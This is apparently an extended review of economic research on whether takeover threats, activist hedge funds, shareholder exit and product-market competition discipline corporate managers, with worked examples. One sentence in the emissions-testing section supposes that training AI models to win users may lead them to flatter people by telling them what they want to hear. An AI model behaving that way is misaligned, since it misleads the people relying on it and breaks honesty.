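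Bertrand and Mullainathan found that wages rose at the protected companies, especially for white-collar workers. The companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Their managers seemed to prefer avoiding trouble, which a chief executive can do by paying staff a little more and putting off closures. Economists had often assumed that managers left to themselves would build empires instead. If the result is right, the threat of a takeover had been affecting companies that never received a bid.

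The study depends on the laws having changed how much managers had to fear a takeover. Michal Barzuza and others have debated how much state law matters to managers, but the most direct challenge is Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan's *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes* (2016). By the time most of the laws passed, a board could adopt a poison pill without asking shareholders, and a pill stops a bidder much more effectively than a three-year wait before a merger. Adding the weaker defense should not have changed how managers ran their companies. Catan and Kahan concluded that the effects found in the studies probably had some other cause.

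In 2018 Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry raised further problems in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*. The effect of a law depends on which other laws the state already had, on the company's own defences and on what the courts had decided about both. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws, so for them the change in protection was not random. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for these factors in nine earlier studies, the conclusions changed substantially.

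Studies of takeover laws also face a statistical problem, described by Andrew Baker, David Larcker and Charles Wang in *How Much Should We Trust Staggered Difference-in-Differences Estimates?* (2022), that affects research on many kinds of law that come into force at different times. Suppose a takeover law reduces profits by a further percentage point each year after it passes, and that one state passes it in 1986 and another in 1989. The standard method uses companies in the first state as part of the comparison group for the second. In 1989 profits fall by a point in both states, so this comparison shows no effect from the second state's law. In other cases the same flaw can create an effect or reverse its sign. When Baker, Larcker and Wang applied corrected methods to published studies in finance and accounting, the results often differed considerably from the originals.

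### Do the laws change how often companies are bid for?

In *Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (2017), Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined whether 17 takeover laws between 1965 and 2014 reduced hostile bids in the first place. Laws that impose a waiting period on mergers, the type that Bertrand and Mullainathan relied on, had no discernible effect on hostile activity. Neither did laws that authorise poison pills. Fair-price laws, which limit two-stage offers, did reduce hostile takeovers.

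This casts doubt on the factory results but does not quite refute them. Deterrence depends on what managers believe, and a chief executive who wrongly thought the new law had made him safe might still have relaxed. But that is a different claim from the original one, and nobody can test it with data on bids alone.

Cain and his co-authors also combined the laws into an index of how exposed each company was to a hostile bid. Companies with more protection were worth less, as one would expect if protected managers waste more. But when a bid arrived, shareholders of protected companies received higher premiums, as supporters of takeover defences had predicted. Both findings could be true, since shareholders collect a premium only if their company receives a bid.

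*Does Takeover Activity Cause Managerial Discipline?* (2015), by Ugur Lel and Darius Miller, studies laws on mergers and acquisitions that made takeovers easier. Countries introduced these laws at different times. After the laws passed, badly performing companies were taken over more often. Their boards also became more likely to dismiss the chief executive, particularly in countries that gave investors little other protection. Directors of takeover targets were more likely to lose their seats.

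The rise in dismissals by boards is the most interesting of these results, because it suggests that a takeover threat can strengthen oversight inside the company. A director who expects to lose her seat in a takeover has a reason to act before one happens. Boards may therefore have already removed many bad managers, which helps explain why researchers who look only at companies that were taken over find so few. The study has two weaknesses. Countries often reform several parts of their company law in the same few years, and the warning from Baker and his co-authors also applies because the laws were adopted at different times.

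### How large is the threat?

Even at the height of hostile takeovers, the average chief executive had only a small risk of losing his job to one. The 40 hostile takeovers in the Fortune 500 sample amount to just under 2% of the companies a year. If about 42% of the top managers concerned lost their jobs, as in Martin and McConnell's sample, then fewer than one manager in a hundred lost his job this way each year. About ten in a hundred left each year anyway. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples from different periods. The risk was higher in declining industries.

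Hostile bids have become much rarer since the 1980s. That alone is weak evidence about deterrence, because a threat that worked perfectly would never need to be carried out. But managers now have stronger defences against bids than when Manne was writing. The direct pressure on most managers is probably slight, unless they fear bids far more than the frequency of bids warrants.

The best-established finding is that top managers leave much more often after a takeover. There is also reasonably good evidence that new owners keep the managers who did well compared with others in their industry. The evidence that bidders seek out badly managed companies is weaker than the evidence that hostile bidders in the 1980s targeted declining industries and sprawling conglomerates. The results from American state laws on whether the threat of a takeover deters bad management are not established. The remaining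 evidence for deterrence is mainly Lel and Miller's findings from abroad and the lower value of American companies protected from takeovers, but something other than the threat of a takeover could explain both.

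## Do activist investors and selling shareholders discipline managers better?

Shareholders who dislike how managers run a company can press for changes or sell their shares without waiting for a takeover bid.

Pension funds and mutual funds, which invest the savings of many people, were among the first to press managers for changes. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) reviews research on these efforts, which found small changes to company rules and no measurable effect on share prices or earnings. A mutual fund has to spread its money over many companies, so it gains little from improving any one of them. It may also hope to sell its services to the company it would be criticising.

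Hedge funds face fewer of these constraints. They are private funds for wealthy people and large institutions, and most of the rules for mutual funds don't apply to them. A hedge fund manager typically takes 2% of the fund's assets each year and 20% of its returns, and can put much of the money into a few companies.

### How a campaign works

An activist fund starts by quietly buying shares at the market price. Once its stake passes 5%, it has to disclose the stake in a public notice called a Schedule 13D, which was due within ten days at the time of these studies. Brav and colleagues collected 1,059 campaigns by 236 funds between 2001 and 2006. The median fund owned 6.3% of the company when it filed, at a cost of $11.9 million, and 9.1% at its peak. Only about one fund in twenty ever owned more than 31.5%.

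In nearly half of the campaigns, the fund then said only that it would talk to the managers about increasing the value of the shares. In the others, it asked for something specific, most often more independent directors, the sale of the company, larger payouts to shareholders or lower costs.

If the managers refuse, the fund can threaten a proxy fight, usually for a few board seats rather than a majority. The table shows how far the funds went. After the first row, the same campaign can appear in more than one row.

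| What the fund did | Share of campaigns |
|---|---|
| Only talked to managers or directors | 48.3% |
| Sought board seats without a confrontation | 11.6% |
| Made a formal proposal or criticised the company in public | 32.0% |
| Threatened a proxy fight or a lawsuit | 7.6% |
| Started a proxy fight | 13.2% |
| Sued the company | 5.4% |
| Tried to take control | 4.2% |

Most campaigns end without a vote. When a fund made a specific demand, the company gave way in about 30% of cases, negotiated in 29% and fought in 41%. The funds achieved their main goal in 41% of these campaigns and part of it in another 26%.

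Pirate Capital's campaign at James River Coal went through all the steps except the vote. In November 2005 the fund disclosed a 7.9% stake, bought at about $33 a share. Three months later it wrote to the board that the chief executive lacked experience running coal mines, and demanded that the company consider selling itself and withdraw its poison pill. In March the company hired Morgan Stanley to look for bidders, and the shares rose more than 10% in a day, to $39.77. Pirate then demanded seats on the board. In August the company gave it three, and Pirate dropped its planned shareholder proposals.

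### What a campaign costs

Manne pointed out that whoever starts a proxy fight pays for it but shares the gain with the other shareholders. In *The Costs of Shareholder Activism* (2013), Nickolay Gantchev estimated that a campaign ending in a proxy fight costs about $10.7 million on average. A fund that owns 9.1% of the company's shares would need the company's value to rise by nearly $118 million to cover that cost.

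The hardware chain is worth only $70 million, so its chief executive has little to fear from a proxy fight at that price. But at a company worth $1 billion, a bidder who pays a 30% premium needs the value to rise by more than $300 million, while the activist still needs a rise of only $118 million. Activism can therefore reach managers of large companies who waste too little to attract a bid. It can also reach managers with strong takeover defences, because the activist needs other shareholders' votes rather than their shares. The companies in Brav and colleagues' sample had more defences than similar companies, and paid their chief executives considerably more.

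The activist's influence depends largely on how other shareholders would vote. Many institutions follow the advice of specialist firms, and the best known, Institutional Shareholder Services, supported the hedge fund in 23 of the 32 cases where the press reported its advice. *Picking Friends Before Picking (Proxy) Fights* (Brav, Jiang and Li, 2017) studied how mutual funds voted in proxy fights between 2008 and 2015. Active funds, whose managers choose which shares to own, supported the activist significantly more often than passive funds did.

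Costs also explain why funds settle. Gantchev estimated that costs use up more than two-thirds of activists' returns, leaving the average activist with almost nothing, although the most successful quarter do better.

### The case that activism works

Brav and colleagues found that the company's shares typically beat the market by about 7% in the 41 trading days around the Schedule 13D filing, and the gain did not reverse over the following year. Two years later, operating profit was higher by about one percentage point of assets. In the year after the filing, chief executives' average pay fell by about $1 million, and the rate at which they left rose by almost ten percentage points compared with similar companies. Martin and McConnell found a much larger increase in departures after takeovers, but a fund can start a campaign for far less money than it takes to buy a company.

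Two of Brav and colleagues' findings suggest that activist funds' skill at spotting cheap shares does not fully explain why the shares rise after the funds buy them. The shares rose almost as much when a fund had already disclosed a substantial stake in an earlier routine filing, so investors seem to have been reacting to news of the campaign rather than of the purchase. And when the fund sold its shares, the price fell only if the campaign had failed.

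Martin Lipton, the lawyer who devised the poison pill, argued that activists push up the share price by cutting investment and leave before the damage shows. He challenged researchers to look at what happened after 24 months. *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) covers five years, using about 2,000 campaigns from 1994 to 2007. The average company's Tobin's Q was 0.47 below its industry average when the campaign began and 0.14 below five years later. Return on assets, measured as profit before interest, tax and depreciation, went from 2.5 percentage points below the industry average to 0.4 points below. The shares did not do unusually badly in the five years after the campaign began, or in the three years after the activist left.

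These figures are good evidence against Lipton's prediction of a decline, but weaker evidence that activists caused the improvement. Only about half of the companies were still in the data after five years, and most of the others had been acquired. More importantly, companies that have recently done badly often recover without help.

### Why the choice of average matters

deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, looked at 1,964 campaigns from 1994 to 2011. When they gave every company the same weight, as earlier researchers usually had, they found much the same as others: a gain of 5.4% around the filing and 5.9% over two years, compared with shares of similar size, valuation and recent performance.

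Almost all of the two-year gain came from the smallest fifth of companies, whose average market value was $22 million and whose shares gained about 36%. Shares of the other four-fifths rose at first, but after three months the gain was no longer distinguishable from chance. After two years they were 1.6% behind, which could also be chance.

Suppose an activist campaigns at two companies. One is worth $20 million and gains 36%, and the other is worth $1 billion and loses 1.6%. The equal-weighted average is a gain of 17.2%, but the first company's shareholders gain $7.2 million and the second's lose $16 million, a combined loss of $8.8 million. The value-weighted average, which counts each company in proportion to its size, is a loss of about 0.9%. deHaan and colleagues found a value-weighted gain of 2.4% around the filing, and a value-weighted return over two years that was indistinguishable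 from zero.

Value weighting is the right way to measure how much money shareholders made. Equal weighting is better suited to judging whether activists discipline managers, because each company has one chief executive whatever its size. But equal weighting doesn't support the earlier conclusion either, because four-fifths of the companies showed no lasting gain.

### Why the comparison companies matter

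Suppose the hardware chain's return on assets has fallen from 9% to 5% over three years, partly because of a slump in house-building. An activist buys a stake, the slump ends, and the return recovers to 7%. To judge whether the activist helped, a researcher compares the company with another chain that also earned 5% in the year before the campaign. If that chain had risen from 3%, it may stay at 5%, and the activist will seem to have added two points. If it had also fallen from 9%, it will probably recover too, and the activist will seem to have added nothing.

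deHaan and colleagues found that this problem affected earlier results. In the three years before a campaign, return on assets fell at the companies that activists chose, while it rose at companies matched only on its level. When they matched on both the level and the trend, the improvement in operating performance disappeared. They found no consistent gain in profit margins or in sales relative to assets either. These tests cover only the 1,455 companies that remained listed for two years.

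Baker (2021), in *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, compares the problem of measuring activism's effects to one economists faced in evaluating job training. People often enter training after losing work, so their earnings would have recovered somewhat anyway, and a simple comparison credits the programme with that recovery. Baker repeated the analyses from four earlier studies on a single set of campaigns from 1994 to 2016, and the estimated effect on return on assets varied widely with the method.

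Baker then used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely an activist was to choose each company in a given year, based on its size, past share returns, dividends, number of analysts and many other characteristics. The comparison gave more weight to companies that resembled the activists' choices. Over five years, the shares of the companies that activists chose beat the market by about 17%, while those of the comparison companies beat it by about 14%. Return on assets and profit margins showed no lasting change.

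Baker's method can correct only for differences that appear in the data. If an activist uses other information about the managers to pick companies that would otherwise have kept declining, the comparison will underestimate his effect. The study is also still a working paper. Even so, two studies with different methods did not find better operating performance after accounting for the companies' earlier decline, so the improvement in the first studies was probably mostly recovery.

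*The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015), by Brav, Jiang and Kim, is the best evidence that activism improves companies. In its census data on individual American factories, productivity fell in the years before a campaign and rose in the three years after it. deHaan and colleagues object that most of its tests compare factories whose earlier trends differed, although one test matches factories on the trend. They also doubt that results for manufacturing plants apply to other businesses.

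### What activists do change

Baker found that activists raise payouts to shareholders and reduce investment, and that companies employ significantly fewer people after a campaign, even if they stay independent. Lower investment may mean that managers have stopped wasting money, as when the hardware chain sold its jet, or that they have stopped spending on things that would have paid off in ten years. One would expect return on assets to rise if activists mostly stopped waste, and to fall eventually if they mostly cut good projects. Baker found neither, but five years may be too short to tell.

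Some of the shareholders' gains may also come at other people's expense. April Klein and Emanuel Zur found that campaigns reduce the wealth of bondholders, whose loans to the company are less safe if it pays out its cash. Brav and colleagues, however, found that share prices rose slightly more at companies with no long-term debt, where no such lenders could lose out. Baker also reports that companies whose profitability improved tended to avoid more tax.

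Activists also make it more likely that someone will buy the company. In deHaan and colleagues' sample, other firms bought 19% of the companies within two years, and shareholders in these gained 26.4% on a value-weighted basis. Nearly all the long-term gains from activism came from these sales. But buyers normally pay a premium, so acquired companies will look like successes. Baker compared companies acquired after an activist got involved with similar companies acquired without an activist's help, and found about the same returns over five years. Activists may therefore increase the number of sales without improving the returns from them.

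Celentano and Levine, in *Shareholder Activism, Takeovers and Managerial Discipline*, estimate a model that includes both activists and takeovers. They find that activism helps some takeovers and replaces others. It helps by reducing conflicts of interest that hinder deals, such as a chief executive's reluctance to sell because he would lose his job. Most of the gain from this goes to the buyers. It replaces takeovers because once an activist has made the managers improve the company, a bidder has little left to gain by removing them. A fall in disciplinary takeovers therefore need not mean that managers are under less pressure.

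Celentano and Levine also estimate that the threat of activism improves chief executives' incentives at companies where no activist has appeared. If the head of one hardware chain cuts waste because an activist has just attacked another, both chains improve, and a comparison between them shows no effect. Studies that compare activists' targets with similar companies, such as those by Baker and by deHaan and colleagues, can therefore find little or no selection effect and still miss deterrence.

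The direct evidence on deterrence conflicts. Gantchev, Oleg Gredil and Chotibhak Jotikasthira found that when an activist discloses a stake, the shares of similar companies rise too, which is consistent with investors expecting those companies' managers to try harder. Hadiye Aslan and Praveen Kumar found that rivals in the same industry lose value on average, apparently because the activist's target becomes a stronger competitor. Celentano and Levine's estimate can't settle the question alone because it depends on their model being roughly right about how managers respond.

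### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman named the two options "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy customers, members and citizens can leave an organisation or complain. Economists had mostly studied leaving, and political scientists complaining. Hirschman asked how the two interact, and observed that easy exit can weaken voice.

His example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed inefficient despite strong competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. Their departure didn't hurt the managers much, because the government covered the railway's losses. Exit disciplines an organisation only if the people who run it suffer when customers leave.

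Shareholders are in a different position. A share that one investor sells must go to another, so selling doesn't take money out of the company. It can lower the share price, which hurts managers who own shares or fear a takeover bid, and it can put the shares into the hands of someone more willing to complain. Brav and colleagues found that activists prefer companies whose shares trade heavily, where it's easier to build a stake quickly.

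### Why the threat to sell can work

Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer argued in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (2009) that a large shareholder can restrain a manager from doing damage if he expects her to find out and sell her shares. Selling might otherwise seem a weak form of discipline, because it happens after the damage is done.

Suppose an investor who owns 5% of the hardware chain knows the trade well. The chief executive wants to open a flagship shop in his home town, which would cut the value of each share from $70 to $60. Having the shop would be worth $100,000 to him personally. He owns 20,000 shares and plans to sell them next month, before the losses show up in the accounts. If nobody finds out before then, he sells at $70 and loses nothing, so he opens the shop.

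But the large investor will sell as soon as she learns of the plan. Other investors know that she follows the company closely but might just need the cash, so the price falls only part of the way, say to $64. The chief executive would then lose $6 on each of his 20,000 shares, or $120,000. That is more than the shop is worth to him, so he gives it up. The investor doesn't have to persuade anyone or pay for a campaign. Her threat is believable because selling would be in her own interest once he went ahead.

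The threat works only if the manager owns shares or has pay tied to the share price, and cares about the price in the near future. If he owned only 10,000 shares, he would open the shop even though he would lose $60,000. Admati and Pfleiderer also found that giving the investor more private information doesn't always make the threat more effective, and that the threat can have quite different effects when the manager is avoiding a useful action rather than taking a harmful one.

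*Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia* (2009), by Alex Edmans, applies the same idea to the short-sightedness that worried Stein. When profits are low, most investors can't tell whether the manager is investing for the long run or failing. A large shareholder has a reason to find out, since she can sell if the news is bad. If she learns that the low profits come from a good investment, she keeps her shares. Her decision to keep or sell brings the price closer to the company's real value, so the manager has less reason to sacrifice the future for this year's profit. If this argument is right, investors who can sell easily make managers more patient, contrary to Lipton's fear.

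Index funds hold every company in a market index, so they can't sell a company's shares when they dislike its managers. Baker writes that the growth of these funds pushed fund managers to engage with companies instead. But passive funds are less inclined to support activists in proxy fights, so many shareholders who can't sell are also rather timid about challenging managers.

### What investors report

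Joseph McCahery, Zacharias Sautner and Laura Starks surveyed institutional investors for *Behind the Scenes* (2016). Most of the 143 who answered were very large. About 63% had talked directly with a company's managers in the previous five years, and 45% had talked with its board without the managers present. About half had sold shares because they were unhappy with a company's performance, and 39% because they were unhappy with its governance.

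The investors typically tried to change the company first and sold if that failed. This fits Hirschman's view that the possibility of exit can strengthen voice, since managers have more reason to listen to a large shareholder who might sell. The finding also means that studies based on public filings miss much of what shareholders do. The survey can't show whether managers changed their behaviour as a result, and investors who answer questions about governance probably care about it more than most.

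### When the harm falls on outsiders

In the cases so far, bad management has hurt the shareholders. *Exit versus Voice* (Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, 2022) considers companies that harm other people, for example by polluting. Suppose the hardware chain's warehouse leaks solvent into a river, causing $10 million of damage to people downstream. Stopping the leak would cost the chain $4 million. Some of its shareholders care about the river and others only about money.

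If the shareholders who care sell, others buy the shares, but at a slightly lower price because they must put more of their money in this one company than they would like. If the sales reduce the chain's market value by $1 million, managers who care only about the share price will not spend $4 million to win it back, and the river will stay as dirty as before. Selling would work only if it cut the price by about $4 a share, which is unlikely when there are plenty of indifferent buyers. A customer boycott has a similar weakness, since indifferent customers buy more when the price falls. This would also limit what customers could achieve by leaving an AI provider that harms strangers.

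Now suppose the shareholders vote on whether to stop the leak. Stopping it would cost a woman with a hundred of the chain's million shares $400 and leave other people about $6 million better off, the $10 million of damage less the $4 million cost. If she gives a stranger's dollar one ten-thousandth of the weight she gives her own, that gain is worth $600 to her, so she votes to stop the leak. If most shareholders feel as she does, the company stops it.

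A small shareholder who sells has very little effect, because another investor takes her place. When she votes, she considers what the whole company should do, and her share of the cost is tiny compared with the benefit to society. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, voting achieves the best outcome for society and selling does not. If most are selfish, they vote to let the company keep polluting, so selling does more good than voting, though neither generally achieves the best outcome.

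The result assumes that shareholders vote as if their own vote will decide the matter, and that somebody gives them the chance to vote. The second assumption is more doubtful. A hedge fund pays for a proxy fight because it expects its shares to rise, and stopping the leak would make them fall.

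## Does competition for customers keep managers honest and efficient?

Managers who face no threat from bidders or shareholders can still lose customers to a cheaper rival. Adam Smith called monopoly a great enemy to good management, and in 1935 the economist John Hicks wrote that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life.

Many economists reason that if wasteful companies lose to their rivals, competition should substitute for corporate governance, the arrangements through which owners control managers. Strong boards, hostile bids and activist investors should then matter much less in competitive industries.

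In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling doubted that competition for customers keeps managers honest and efficient. A dollar that the manager wastes costs the owners a dollar whether the company is a monopoly or has fifty rivals, so the owners have the same reason to stop him either way. Competition therefore has to work through something other than the owners' motives, such as what they can find out or what happens to the manager when the company does badly.

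### Why the models disagree

Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, considers companies whose costs rise and fall together. Some are run by their owners and waste nothing. Others are run by hired managers, and their owners see the profit but not the costs.

Suppose the hardware chain sells a drill for $100. It pays the factory $70 and needs $20 to run the shops, which leaves the $10 of profit that the owners expect. Then the factory cuts its price to $60 for everyone. If the price in the shops stays at $100, the manager can still give the owners $10 and waste the other $10 on spare staff and an easier life. But the owner-run shops now earn more on each drill, so they try to sell more, which pushes the shop price down to $92 and leaves the manager only $2 to waste.

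Hart assumes that managers want enough money to live on and don't value any more than that, so a bonus can't persuade them to work harder. Scharfstein's *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack* (1988) assumes instead that managers value extra money. Owners can then offer more pay for more profit, and the best offer for the owners changes as competition grows. In this model, competition can make slack worse. Scharfstein concluded that economists did not yet understand exactly how competition affects incentives. Most chief executives probably do value extra money, so Hart's result is a weak basis for claiming that competition generally reduces slack.

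Klaus Schmidt's *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (1997) shows how competition could either raise or lower managers' effort. More rivals make a badly run company more likely to close, which gives its manager a reason to work. They also reduce the company's profits, which can make the manager's hard work less valuable to the owners.

Suppose the chain's chief executive could renegotiate with all its suppliers. If he works hard at it, costs will certainly fall. If he doesn't, there is an even chance they will fall anyway, so if they do, the owners can't be sure whether he tried. Avoiding the effort is worth $100,000 to him. His job is worth $400,000 more to him than any other he could get, and he loses it if the chain closes.

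With no rivals, the chain never closes. The owners would have to offer the manager a $200,000 bonus for lower costs, because hard work raises his chance of getting it by only half. If a few rivals arrive and the chain has a 25% chance of closing unless its costs fall, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to him, so a $100,000 bonus is enough. But the rivals also take some of the chain's sales, which makes lower costs worth less to the owners.

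| | No rivals | A few rivals | Many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of closing if costs don't fall | 0% | 25% | 35% |
| Bonus needed to make him work hard | $200,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Value of lower costs to the owners | $380,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Owners' expected gain from his hard work | $190,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Do the owners pay the bonus? | No | Yes | No |

The owners gain half the value of lower costs, because they would have got lower costs half the time without paying. They pay him to work hard only when there are a few rivals. If the risk of closing rose to 50%, he would work hard without any bonus, so the outcome depends on whether his fear grows faster than the owners' profits shrink. Schmidt identifies circumstances in which competition always reduces slack, but in general effort may rise as the first rivals enter and fall once competition gets too intense.

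Competition also gives a board rivals to compare its manager with. But Golan, Parlour and Rajan (2015), in *Competition, managerial slack, and corporate governance*, model a case in which competition makes it harder to tell from a company's results what its manager did, so getting him to work costs more. They also show that a company's value can rise while its managers slack more, so a researcher who looks only at company values may miss the extra slack.

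### Competition and productivity in Britain

Theory can't settle which effect is larger. Stephen Nickell reviewed it in *Competition and Corporate Performance* (1996) and found the arguments in favour of competition less than overwhelming. He then studied total factor productivity at about 670 British companies. This measures how much a company produces from given amounts of labour, capital and other inputs, so a company can raise it by wasting less. Productivity grew significantly faster in companies that had more competitors or earned lower rents (profit above the normal cost of capital).

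The result fits the idea that competition makes managers try harder, but it also fits other explanations. For example, companies with many rivals have more successes and failures to learn from. Nickell also suggested that competition may do little to make any one company efficient, and may work instead by letting many companies try and only the best survive.

Factory records support that suggestion. In British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992, about 90% of the growth in total factor productivity came from the closure of less efficient plants and the opening or expansion of better ones. Much of this happened within companies that owned several plants and closed the poor ones themselves. Studies that leave out failed companies tend to exaggerate how much competition raises productivity growth in the survivors. Competition may therefore improve efficiency mostly through selection and less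 through deterrence.

Dryden, Nickell and Nicolitsas (1996), in *What Makes Firms Perform Well?*, tested more directly whether other kinds of pressure can replace competition. Productivity grew faster in companies that owed a large part of their cash flow in interest, and in companies with a dominant outside shareholder from the financial sector. They found some evidence that either could substitute for competition. Managers who must pay a bank or satisfy a powerful investor may have little room to slacken, even if they have few rivals.

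In *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?* (2005), Vicente Cuñat and Maria Guadalupe studied how owners respond to competition. The pound rose suddenly in 1996, which made foreign goods cheaper in Britain and put more pressure on industries open to trade than on sheltered ones. Companies in industries where competition increased tied pay more closely to performance, especially for executives, as the hardware chain's owners do when the first few rivals arrive. This suggests that, at least in this episode, thinner profits did not stop owners from paying for effort, though the study measured pay, not effort.

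### Do takeover laws matter only where competition is weak?

If competition replaces governance, weakening governance should do little harm in competitive industries and more harm elsewhere. Giroud and Mueller tested this in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2009), using the same 30 state waiting-period laws as Bertrand and Mullainathan's factory study.

Giroud and Mueller measured competition by adding up the squares of the market shares in each industry, with a higher score meaning weaker competition. Five chains of equal size score 0.2, while two chains with 80% and 20% of sales score 0.68. They made the same kind of comparison as the factory study, but asked whether the laws reduced return on assets more in industries with weaker competition. Their data cover 10,960 companies from 1976 to 1995.

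On average, return on assets fell by 0.6 percentage points after a law passed, from a typical level of about 7.4%. In the most concentrated fifth of industries it fell by 1.5 points, or $1.5 million a year for a chain with $100 million of assets. In the most competitive fifth it fell by only 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. When newspapers first reported a law, share prices fell by about half a percent in concentrated industries and hardly moved in competitive ones.

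Wages, overheads and payments to suppliers rose, but only in industries with weak competition. Investment and acquisitions did not change. The managers seem to have stopped haggling with suppliers and unions rather than started expanding their companies.

But all of this depends on the laws having made managers feel safer. Catan and Kahan doubt that they did, and this study is among those they question. In a 2015 draft of their study, Karpoff and Wittry found that the laws had no significant effect on any of seven outcomes, including return on assets, at companies that had takeover defences of their own. They also point out that 38 states had stronger laws against takeovers until the Supreme Court struck one down in 1982. Giroud and Mueller's data begin in 1976, so many companies were strongly protected during several of the years counted as unprotected.

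The difference between industries supports the study, because a law that did nothing should do nothing in any industry. If the laws did not cause the pattern, either something else hurt companies in concentrated industries in the same states and years, or the pattern is a coincidence. Coincidence is more plausible than it sounds, because dozens of researchers have used these laws to study different outcomes, and some will find an effect by luck. *Reusing Natural Experiments*, by Davidson Heath and colleagues, applied stricter tests that allow for this, and many of the published results were no longer statistically significant. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, used newer statistical methods and found little evidence that the laws reliably changed anything. If he is right, Giroud and Mueller's comparison cannot show whether competition replaces governance,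 because the laws did not change governance.

In a companion paper that does not rely on the laws, *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices*, Giroud and Mueller compared companies with strong and weak governance. Weakly governed companies had lower share returns, worse operating performance and lower values, but only in industries with little competition. Activist hedge funds were also more likely to target them in those industries, where one would expect more waste to remove. The weakness of this comparison is that companies choose their own rules. Managers who expect trouble may adopt more defences, in which case bad performance would explain the rules rather than result from them.

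Overall, there is moderate evidence that competition makes industries more efficient and weaker evidence that it makes the other checks on managers unnecessary.

### When dishonesty is cheaper

Competition tends to punish waste because waste raises a company's costs. But dishonesty often lowers costs, and Andrei Shleifer argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) that competition can then spread conduct that people usually blame on greed.

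One of his examples is child labour. Suppose a workshop needs $100 to make a carpet with adult weavers and $80 with children. One owner hires children and sells carpets at $90. The other owners lose $10 on every carpet they sell at his price, and if they keep charging $100 they lose their customers. Some of them hire children too. Competition drives the price towards $80, and an owner who still refuses, who may be the best manager in the trade, has to cover his losses from his own savings or close.

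A monopolist can afford to be decent in ways that an owner facing competition can't. The slack that lets a manager keep a company jet also lets him pay adult wages instead of employing children when nobody forces him to, so competition that removes the slack removes both.

Bribery works in much the same way. A shopkeeper who bribes a customs official to let his goods in duty-free can undercut shopkeepers who pay the duty. Earnings manipulation does not lower production costs, but a company that exaggerates its profits has a higher share price, so it can raise money more cheaply and buy other companies with its own shares. Managers of honest companies, whose results now look poor by comparison, come under pressure to exaggerate as well. Here the market checks described earlier make things worse, because a low share price attracts bidders and activists.

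Shleifer did not conclude that competition harms ethics in the long run. He argued that competition makes countries richer, and that richer people are more willing to pay for decent behaviour and to support laws that require it. Parents also stop sending their children to work as their incomes rise. The argument is reasonable for child labour over several decades, but it offers little help to people a company is harming now.

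The argument also depends on enforcement. If an inspector catches one workshop in ten, a fine of more than $200 a carpet would on average cost an owner more than the $20 saved by hiring children, and the honest owner would no longer be at a disadvantage. Where enforcement is weak, competition should make the misconduct more common.

If Shleifer's argument is right, companies facing more competition should avoid more tax, because hiding profits from the tax office saves money just as cutting the wage bill does. Hongbin Cai and Qiao Liu, in *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2009), compared the profits that Chinese industrial companies reported with estimates of what they had really earned. They found that companies facing more competition did avoid more tax. But underreported profits can only be estimated, and industries with thin margins may differ from others in ways that affect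 the estimate.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

Customers in the carpet trade want a cheap carpet and may not know who made it, but in vehicle emissions testing the customer wants the misconduct itself. Many American states rely on private garages to check whether cars pollute too much. The garages' customers are the drivers, not the people who breathe the fumes. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs and come back, so he would rather go to a garage that will pass it anyway.

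Thomas Hubbard studied vehicle emissions tests in California in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002). Drivers were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. They also considered how often a garage failed other people's cars. A strict garage therefore loses business even if every car it fails deserves to fail.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, used 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State to examine whether competition makes garages more lenient. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, presumably because those drivers had somewhere else to go. Competition made the garages more responsive to their customers, which is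 normally the main argument in its favour. Training AI models to win users may similarly lead them to tell people what they want to hear.

The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates without observing any cheating, and a garage in a competitive area might pass more cars because its customers maintain them better. Differences between cars are a less convincing explanation for the loss of customers, which gives garages a reason to be lenient.

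The state also limits what garages can charge for a test, which may matter a great deal. A garage that can't attract drivers with a lower price has to offer them something else, and an easy pass costs it almost nothing. If garages could set their own prices, they would probably compete partly on price, although drivers facing an expensive repair might still choose the lenient garage. Bennett and his co-authors found that new garages, which have no regular customers yet, used leniency to get established. A state that licenses more garages to give drivers more choice may therefore get less accurate tests.

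## Why do markets often miss hidden misconduct until a company collapses?

Drivers who wanted an easy emissions test could find out which garages offered one. Most customers and investors would leave a company if they knew it was dishonest. Whether the fear of losing them keeps a company honest depends on how much it would lose and how likely they are to find out.

### When a good name is worth protecting

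Klein and Leffler asked how buyers could get good quality if no court enforced any promise, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Suppose a good drill costs the hardware chain $70 to supply and a shoddy one that looks the same costs $50. Buyers notice the difference only when they use the drill. If competition has pushed the price down to $70, the chain earns nothing on a good drill and $20 on a shoddy one. It will cheat even if every customer hears about it and never comes back, because it made no profit from selling them good drills. Buyers who understand this won't pay more than $50 for any drill, so the good ones disappear from the shops.

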